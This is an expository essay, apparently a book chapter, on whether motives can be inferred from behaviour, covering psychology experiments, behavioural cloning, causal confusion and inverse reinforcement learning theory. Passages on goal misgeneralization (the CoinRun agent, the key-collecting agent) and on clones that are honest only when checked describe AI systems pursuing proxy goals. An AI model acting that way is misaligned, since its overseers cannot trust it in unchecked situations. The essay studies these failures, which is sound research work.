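Hein and colleagues could match patterns of brain connections to motives only because they knew which motive they had tried to produce. Someone who scanned a stranger's brain during a spontaneous act of kindness would not have that information. The patterns could also reflect the different experiences the researchers used to activate the motives.

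van Baar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting people choose their own strategy while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In rounds with a multiplier of four, guilt-averse and inequity-averse people returned similar amounts but showed different patterns of activity. The opportunists then provided a test. In 19 of the 21, activity looked more like that of inequity-averse people when the multiplier was two and more like that of guilt-averse people when it was six, just as their choices did. The comparison rests on only five guilt-averse people, and the researchers needed the revealing rounds to classify anyone in the first place. A brain scan can extend what a well-designed choice has shown to situations where behaviour looks the same, but it has not yet replaced such choices.

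Motives can also combine. The review *The bright and dark sides of egoism* reanalysed brain scans of 31 people who made helpful choices out of empathy, sometimes with a monetary bonus for themselves. Brain activity differed when there was a bonus, which suggests that self-interest can change how people process a kind act as well as how often they do it.

### Motives that no test has separated

Batson reached his conclusion by elimination. He compared concern for others with six self-interested explanations, rejected all six, and tentatively accepted concern for others. This works only if the list of alternatives is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a God who sees everything and may punish those who refuse to help. Sealed envelopes and promises of anonymity would not remove their fear of divine punishment, so these measures cannot rule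 it out as a motive.

The list must also include motives that are neither selfish nor sympathetic. A person may help because a custom of her community requires it, or out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, with no further goal in mind. Batson used "principlism" for motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, which comes close to acting from duty. He wrote that he knew of no clear evidence on whether people ever act on such a goal.

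To isolate duty in Kant's sense, an experimenter would have to remove every other motive that could have produced the act, as Kant did for his imaginary philanthropist. But she can remove only the motives she has thought of and knows how to remove. Hiding a choice from the public, for example, does not remove a shopkeeper's pride in his own honesty.

### What ordinary records leave out

These experiments provided information about motives because the researchers created situations that seldom occur in everyday life. An ordinary record of trustees' behaviour would resemble a long series of rounds with a multiplier of four. However long the record was, it would not show what any trustee would return if the investor were mistaken about the multiplier.

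Ordinary records also mix people with different motives. If the 57 participants had behaved exactly as the table predicts, their average return with a multiplier of six would have been about 22 tokens, which matches none of the four motives. A model that learned this average would behave like none of the participants. The researchers could separate the motives because they knew which choices each person had made, but records of conduct often combine many people's choices without identifying who made them.

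Even when a revealing situation occurs, the record may leave out what made it revealing. A return of 20 tokens out of 60 looks stingy to someone who does not know that the investor expected 20. In the dictator game, the important fact is that a person did not press a button, and few records list the questions people chose not to ask. A sales book would not show that the shopkeeper suspected his scales and left them untested. People also have reason to hide choices that reflect badly on them, so the sales that would best distinguish an honest merchant from a prudent one are among the least likely to appear in his books.

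Developers who want data that distinguish motives may therefore have to create situations that reveal those motives themselves, and record what each person knew, believed and stood to lose. Researchers can use the same method on artificial agents, because what an agent believes and stands to lose is easier to vary than it is for a person.

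## What a model learns by copying conduct

A developer who cannot set up situations that reveal the demonstrators' motives may have only ordinary records of their conduct to train on. How much a behavioural clone can learn about those motives from the records depends on how its training measures success.

### What cloning optimises

The measure is a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) gives the standard formula:

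loss(π) = E[−log π(a|s)]

Here s is a situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to that action. E is the average over all recorded pairs of situation and action. With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is zero if the model gave the action a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong.

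Suppose that demonstrators face the same situation many times and act honestly in a fraction p of cases. A model that predicts honesty with probability q has an average loss of −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) states the general result that, apart from a constant that training cannot change, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' choices and the model's. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical, so the ideal clone takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrators did in that situation.

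A motive affects the loss only through the actions it leads to, so two groups of people who do the same things for different reasons have the same ideal clone.

### Cloning shopkeepers with different motives

Suppose a developer records many shopkeepers, of whom 40 per cent act from duty and 60 per cent for the sake of their reputation. As in the earlier Bayes calculation, the first group is honest in 95 per cent of the sales that nobody can check, and the second in 30 per cent. If every shopkeeper makes the same number of such sales, the share of honest ones is:

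0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56

A clone that fits the pooled records as well as possible will be honest in 56 per cent of unchecked sales. No shopkeeper in the group behaves like this, but the clone's average loss is 0.69, lower than the 1.35 for a model that behaves like the dutiful shopkeepers and the 0.83 for one that behaves like the others. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) proves that, unless all the demonstrators behave identically, a single cloned policy cannot fit them as well as separate policies can.

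If the developer deleted the dishonest sales, the ideal clone would always be honest in sales like these. The motives behind the data would still be mixed, because about a third of the honest sales (0.18 of the original 0.56) came from shopkeepers who usually cheat when nobody can check.

The problem is worse when the developer has recorded only sales that customers could check, and the sellers were honest in all of them. The loss then has no term for sales that customers could not check. A model that is always honest and a model that cheats whenever customers cannot check both have a loss of zero, however many checkable sales the developer adds. Which one training produces depends on the model's design and what it learned before, because both fit the records equally well.

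### Motive as a hidden variable

There is a good reply to this on the model's behalf. The pooled clone treats every sale as if a new shopkeeper were making it, but a model that can see what the same shopkeeper did earlier can predict him better. After one honest unchecked sale, the probability that duty moves him rises from 0.40 to 0.38 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.68. The chance that his next unchecked sale is honest is then:

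0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.30 ≈ 0.74

The table gives the same calculation for other histories.

| Earlier unchecked sales | Probability that duty moves him | Chance that the next one is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| One honest | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Two honest | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Three honest | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| One dishonest | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Using the first sale to predict the second reduces the average loss on the second from 0.69 to 0.60, so training pushes the model to do this. The shopkeeper's motive acts as a hidden variable, which never appears in the data but makes the data easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text. People's traits and values persist from one document to the next, so a model that infers them can better predict what a person will write.

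The clone also behaves differently when it runs the shop itself. It is honest in its first unchecked sale with probability 0.56, and from then on it treats its own record as the shopkeeper's history. Each clone eventually behaves like one kind of real shopkeeper, but which kind depends on chance. About 40 per cent end up honest 95 per cent of the time, and the rest end up honest 30 per cent of the time.

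But a model could make all these predictions by counting past honest sales, so the hidden variable need not be a motive. Distinguishing duty from pride in one's own honesty would also add nothing to its predictions if both lead to the same sales. Written records could make the distinction useful, since a proud man may describe his honesty differently from a dutiful one, but the model might then mainly learn how each kind of person talks.

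### Evidence that models represent the people they imitate

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used an artificial encyclopedia to test whether trained models infer such variables. One third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, another third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. Each article had one unnamed author and listed ten statements which that author believed. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles.

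Most of the model's articles were coherent, although the encyclopedia was not. About a third were consistent with the first kind of author and about a third with the second. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind, 89 per cent of the statements the model produced were ones those authors believed. The model therefore represented the author and used that representation to generate text.

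While this experiment was about beliefs, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied goals in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained models to predict the next actions and observations of agents that had to visit coloured locations in a particular order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. The training records never stated the agents' goals, but in the simpler of two environments, the researchers could tell from a model's internal state which location an agent was heading for, with growing confidence as the agent moved.

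Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller for each goal to alter the model's internal state. They switched the controllers on in sequence to get the model to complete longer routes in orders it had never seen. The goal was easy to read from the middle of the network through to its final layers, but controllers worked best near the middle. This suggests that layers where researchers can detect a goal are not always good places to change what the model does.

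Full-sized language models have internal representations of character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had a model write as a character with a trait and as one without it, then took the difference between its average internal states in the two cases. This difference is a direction in the space of internal states, and adding it while the model writes makes the model express the trait more strongly. With the "evil" direction added, for example, a model advised keeping the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and returning the wallet empty. In OLMo-3-7B, usable directions formed within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant.

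These findings are good evidence against the view that a language model can only match surface patterns, but they don't show that it learns motives in the Kantian sense. An agent heading for the red square may have many reasons for going there. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a disposition to behave in a certain way and use another model to score how strongly the text shows it, so their method would not distinguish two characters who return wallets for different reasons. Andreas warns that learning hidden variables from unlabelled data often produces the wrong ones, and suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

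### Representing a motive and being moved by it

A novelist can work out what a swindler would do next without wanting to swindle anyone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author in this way. In one of its examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's desire for the job but does not have to share it.

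Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that language models already grasp human values such as fairness before anyone trains them to behave well, because they have absorbed the web of meanings that people attach to those values. Even if they are right, this doesn't show whether the models are motivated by those values. A successful swindler also grasps fairness, since he must know the fair price to charge slightly more and still sound sincere.

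However, the comparison with a novelist is limited, because a language model that runs a shop acts by producing text. A novelist who imagines a theft takes nothing from anybody, but a model that predicts its character would quote a fair price quotes that price by writing the prediction out. Its representation of the character's honesty can then cause honest conduct, so in a sense honesty moves the model.

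A pure imitator has no reason of its own to stay honest. A shopkeeper who acts from duty still has the same reason to be honest after one lapse. For the clone, a lapse of its own is evidence about which kind of shopkeeper it is imitating. In the example, a dishonest first sale lowers the clone's chance of being honest in the next sale from 56 per cent to 33 per cent.

Developers train the model further to try to make it play one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the resulting preferences belong only to that character. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences also affected what it wrote as the user. The user's message offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and the model continued the message to give the result. In an example where it strongly preferred one task, it wrote the result that led to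 that task 88 per cent of the time and the opposite result 1 per cent of the time. Across many pairs of tasks, the base model, which had not had the further training, typically treated the two results as about equally likely.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on stories about human characters can give the Assistant those characters' traits. Representing other people's motives may therefore affect how a model itself behaves.

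### Copying the wrong cue

The clone described so far makes the best possible use of its data. Real clones often fail to, and one well-known failure is to mistake something that accompanies an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same video. The first can see the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and predicts the recorded driver very well. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after it brakes. The second model, with the dashboard hidden, learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

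The researchers reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by giving the model the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, the clone given this action predicted unseen demonstrations better than the clone without it but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which a model given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it but had about twice as many collisions.

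Watching more recordings might not reveal the mistake, because braking and the light always go together in them. Someone has to change one without the other. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act on any subset of the available information. They then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagree, or let the policies act and see which score best. Psychologists use the same strategy when they separate two motives by changing a person's circumstances.

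Later work has found many versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes clones that learn to repeat their last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the data usually do, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Some researchers blame the difference between the situations in the data and those the clone's own actions lead to, rather than causal confusion. Each version has needed its own remedy or expensive help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one version works on another.

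Moral judgements can go wrong in a similar way. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Its ratings of 30 moral scenarios correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.99). Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario, for example from cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" to cutting it off "to shave him".

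The correlation fell to 0.61. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points on a scale from −4 to 4, and Centaur's by 1.25. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, moved by only 0.42 and rated the shave almost as harshly as the humiliation. Newer and more capable models may do better on these sentences, but the experiment shows that a model's ratings can match people's on familiar cases while giving too little weight to the detail that made people approve or disapprove.

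### Errors that compound

A clone can also fail because its actions affect the situations it meets next. A good driver's demonstrations show the car in the middle of the lane. If the clone drifts a little, it reaches a position that is rare in its data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Someone who wants to stay on the road can work out how to steer back, but the clone may have no example of this to copy.

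Ross and Bagnell analysed in 2010 how a clone's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a task has H steps, and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrator would meet. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the clone would make about εH mistakes in total. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, and the total grows in proportion to εH². With ε at 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if they don't affect later steps and about 5 in the worst case. In DAgger, a common remedy, the clone acts and the demonstrator then says what it should have done in the situations it reached.

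*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can do much better than the old bound suggests. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the clone uses one policy throughout, the total error need only grow in proportion to H. If the total reward at stake doesn't depend on the task's length, that length may not matter at all. When experts vary their actions at random, as the shopkeepers in the example do, growth with the square of H can still be unavoidable, unless conditions are favourable and mistakes are easy to recover from.

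The problem is worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone with a smooth, deterministic policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances would die away on their own. In their proof, the demonstrations are consistent with two different physical systems, and corrections that steady one destabilise the other. Cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are varied enough. More complex policies can also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces the growth of errors.

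Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, which is the more favourable of the two cases. But even the best of these guarantees covers only how well the clone performs compared with the demonstrator.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Rewarding the right outcome directly, instead of training by imitation, can fail for a similar reason, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right.

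The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out whether it was heading for the wall at the end, they made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. It had learned to move right, which in training had earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

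A reader who saw only the agent's score could mistake this for partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, while a simple program that kept moving right and jumping, without looking for the coin, got it in 55.5 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It received points only for opening chests. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Judging by its behaviour, collecting keys had become a goal in itself rather than only a means to the reward.

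Like the pooled sales records, the original levels had no cases in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find it anywhere in the level.

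*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes this further by concentrating training on levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. The paper proves that if this training fully succeeded, the agent could not make the coin agent's mistake. In its experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though not perfect. The method needs levels in which the two goals require different actions, and a score that is correct in all of them.

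## Inferring the values behind conduct

A behavioural clone may go badly wrong in a sale unlike any in the shopkeeper's records. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to help in such cases by inferring the reward function behind the shopkeeper's conduct.

Economists independently developed a very similar method, called dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people would respond to untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that economists cannot tell from past records what would happen if it fell. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish consumers want from their cars, then calculated how those consumers would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol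 would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Machine learning researchers more often want to train an agent. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using the resulting reward function to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The method works for some purposes, but recommending good routes doesn't require the one true account of why people drive as they do.

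### Rewards that would make the conduct rational

Researchers usually describe a demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations (called states), the available actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R assigns a score to what happens at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, a coin earned one step later counts as 0.9 of a coin now. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the demonstrator then acts as well as possible.

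A perfectly rational demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy π rational in this sense. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action a, R must satisfy:

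(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Pπ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows π, and Pa is the same table for someone who always takes action a. I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward that π earns from each state. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to prospects at least as good as those from a.

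A reward that is zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero. A shopkeeper who valued nothing would have no reason to prefer one price to another, so the honest price would be as good as any other.

Many less trivial functions usually satisfy it too. Suppose that overcharging a customer gains the shopkeeper 2 coins, but that a customer who can compare prices will find out and take away future trade worth 10 coins. Let h be the value in coins that he places on an honest sale for its own sake. Honesty is then rational when selling to such a customer as long as h is at least 2 − 10 = −8. The records fit a man who loves honesty (h = 50), a man who does not care about it (h = 0), and a man who would enjoy cheating (h = −5) but is deterred by the loss of trade.

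Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the candidate reward functions. One favoured functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Another, explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, penalised functions that give non-zero rewards in many states. These rules produce a single usable answer, but a simple explanation of the shopkeeper's prices may still be wrong.

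Failing to identify an expert's values matters less to an engineer who only wants a system that imitates the expert well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown standard, without recovering that standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise distinguishes between inferring preferences to imitate someone, where they need only help with the imitation, and inferring them to understand what motivates the person, where they have to be right.

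### Ambiguity that well-chosen situations can remove

Amin and Singh separate the ambiguity that researchers can reduce from the ambiguity that would remain however many situations they observed, which they call representational unidentifiability. The second kind includes the zero reward, which fits any conduct. It also includes changes of scale, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them never changes what a rational person does. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh argue that the ambiguity of scale is harmless, much like the choice between dollars and cents. They do not require an algorithm to identify the zero reward, because a person who values nothing may behave exactly like one who values something.

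Experimental unidentifiability, by contrast, arises when two sets of values lead to the same acts in the observed situation but would lead to different acts elsewhere. The shopkeepers with h = 50 and h = −5 are an example. Amin and Singh prove that a researcher who can set any transition probabilities can remove this ambiguity completely, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

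A simplified version of the shopkeeper's case shows why so few are enough. Suppose h lies between 0 and 64 coins. The researcher can arrange sales nobody can check and decide how much the shopkeeper would gain by cheating. If he stays honest when cheating would bring him 32 coins, then h is at least 32, and she tries 48 next. Each sale halves the range, so six sales fix h to within one coin. Psychologists also separate motives by changing people's circumstances, but Amin and Singh can guarantee success because they assume the person is perfectly rational.

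Researchers can seldom choose any environment they like. Amin and Singh show that when the choice is limited to a fixed list, repeatedly picking the environment expected to reveal the most is nearly optimal. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration each time it surprises her with a poor choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that one environment may not be enough even with unlimited feedback. Its example has two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in one works in both, but feedback in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures when the agent moves.

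### Demonstrators who make random mistakes

Real people do not always choose the best action. The most common way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, he chooses at random, and as it grows he approaches perfect rationality.

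The frequency of a noisy shopkeeper's lapses shows how much better he thinks honesty is than cheating, whereas a perfectly rational shopkeeper's choice would reveal only which option he prefers. If the noisy shopkeeper is honest in 95 per cent of a given type of sale, then β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 2.94. The difference is therefore 2.94 if β is 1, and 1.47 if β is 2.

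Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much such conduct reveals about the reward function if a researcher knows the person's whole policy and has a correct model of the person's mistakes. Two kinds of ambiguity remain under Boltzmann rationality and under a related model in which the person also gets a bonus for varying their choices.

Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to state s′. Over an endless series of steps, the discounted sum of these additions is minus the Φ of the starting state, whatever the person does. Suppose Φ is 10 when a shopkeeper has a good name and 0 when he has a bad one, and γ is 0.9. The altered reward function deducts 10 when he loses his good name, adds 9 when he regains it and deducts 1 for each step on which he keeps it. A shopkeeper who valued only coins would run his shop in exactly the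 same way as one who also had these feelings about his reputation.

The other ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results, because different ways of assigning reward to those results can have the same average. Suppose customers notice 10 per cent of overcharges. One reward function deducts 1 for every overcharge, and another deducts 10 only when the customer notices. The average deduction per overcharge is 1 either way, so both functions predict the same conduct, even though the first looks like a dislike of cheating and the second like a fear of getting caught.

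Neither ambiguity matters in practice within the environment where the researcher observed the person, because all the functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. Assuming that the person is perfectly rational leaves more ambiguity, because in all but the simplest environments, functions that share the same best policies may rank the others differently.

The harm comes when circumstances change. Suppose that overcharging gains the shopkeeper half a coin and that customers now notice only 1 per cent of overcharges. If he dislikes cheating, he still loses the equivalent of 1 coin per overcharge, so he stays honest. If he only fears exposure, he loses an average of 0.1, so he would come out ahead by cheating. The feelings about reputation cause a similar problem when the discount factor changes. If γ were 0.5, the additions would no longer cancel and would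 amount to a bonus of 8 for every later step he spent with a good name.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If the transition probabilities change at all, some reward functions that fitted the old conduct are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

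Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these limits more precise without removing them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that potential shaping remains however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula, from earlier work, for every reward function that fits a policy π when the person gets a bonus for variety:

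r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Here ν can be any function of the state and time that equals zero at the final time, and E is the average over the states that might come next. Each choice of ν gives a different reward function that explains the conduct perfectly. If ν is zero throughout, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. One perfect explanation of the shopkeeper's behaviour is therefore that he values doing whatever he usually does.

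### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these results assume that the researcher has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred values become unreliable. Boltzmann rationality tolerates a mistaken β, because β only changes the scale of the rewards. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the model also tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as people still choose the best action more often than any other. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error.

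Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that, under any of the standard models, even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities the person expects makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. This is worrying because nobody knows a shopkeeper's exact discount factor. A good deal of evidence also suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate, but are especially impatient about the near future.

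These worst-case results prove that the error is large for some reward functions, but the typical error could be much smaller. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this most clearly for another finding, that tiny inaccuracies in the observed policy can lead to large errors. The proof of that finding relies on people who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate expect such people to be rare.

### Separating what someone values from how he errs

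Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that conduct alone is not enough to learn a person's values and errors together, so a researcher who has only conduct to work from cannot avoid choosing a model this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is his reward function and p is his planner, the process that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all his skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair is compatible with his observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what he does. They assume that the researcher knows the environment and what the person would do in every possible state, so further observation cannot teach her anything.

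Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

This means that any conduct is compatible with any values if the researcher assumes nothing about how the person plans. Observing the person in more environments, which helped Amin and Singh, doesn't help here, because for any values, some way of planning would produce the observed conduct in all of them.

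Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The person values nothing, and his planner produces π regardless.
- He values exactly what he does. His reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He values the opposite of what he does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

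Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The table compares them with two more natural explanations of why a shopkeeper cheats only when nobody can see him. As before, overcharging gains him 2 coins but costs him 10 in future trade if he is seen.

| What he values | Scores when seen (honest, cheat) | Scores when unseen (honest, cheat) | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0, −8 | 0, 2 | Takes the higher score |
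| Honesty | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher score when seen, gives in to temptation when unseen |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the scores |
| Exactly what he does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher score |
| The opposite of what he does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower score |

Every row predicts the same sales, but the shopkeeper would need very different help depending on which row describes him. An assistant that wanted to serve his values would help him resist temptation if he valued honesty and avoid detection if he valued profit.

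Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss from a wrong guess as regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the assistant's policy earns. They borrow a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have.

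A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant must buy either accurate or crooked scales without knowing which the shopkeeper wants, and he values the kind he wants at 1 and the other kind at −1. If the assistant buys the wrong kind, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever kind he wants. No other strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

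### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The degenerate explanations look absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, surprisingly, that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones.

They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. With a few more instructions, such a program can run the planner on the reward function and produce the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. It also takes only a few instructions to turn a policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these must be among the simplest compatible pairs.

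Looking for the shortest description of the shopkeeper's conduct doesn't justify inferring his values from it, even if that description has to mention them. A program could use his real values and his real way of planning to work out what he will do, then present the result as the fixed routine of a man who values nothing. This program would be only a few lines longer than the true account.

A preference for simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of values from its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with the conduct, so is a pair with the values −R and a planner that reverses the values it is given before pursuing them. The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program. A shopkeeper who wants profit and plans well is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants poverty but always plans in a way that defeats that aim.

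Armstrong and Mindermann prove Theorem 1 and the compatibility of the three degenerate pairs. They describe their main claims about simplicity as semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that describes the true pair in a single character. They also prove formal versions of these claims for languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

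They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic account of human bias would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. They support this with qualitative arguments, not a proof. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. Even if it is false, that preference cannot pick out the right pair, because the opposite values remain about as simple as the true ones.

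In an appendix, they consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. They argue that similar constructions get around both proposals.

### Assumptions people share

People judge each other's values and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and since their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a machine with a small set of them could learn the rest from data.

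Shared assumptions easily rule out the last three rows of the table. Nobody believes that a man who has run a profitable shop for thirty years longs for poverty, and an engineer can build that judgement into a model without much controversy. Shared assumptions help much less in deciding whether he is selfish or weak, because both are common and even his neighbours might disagree.

Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that such judgements vary. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An engineer who builds in normative assumptions must therefore decide whose to use.

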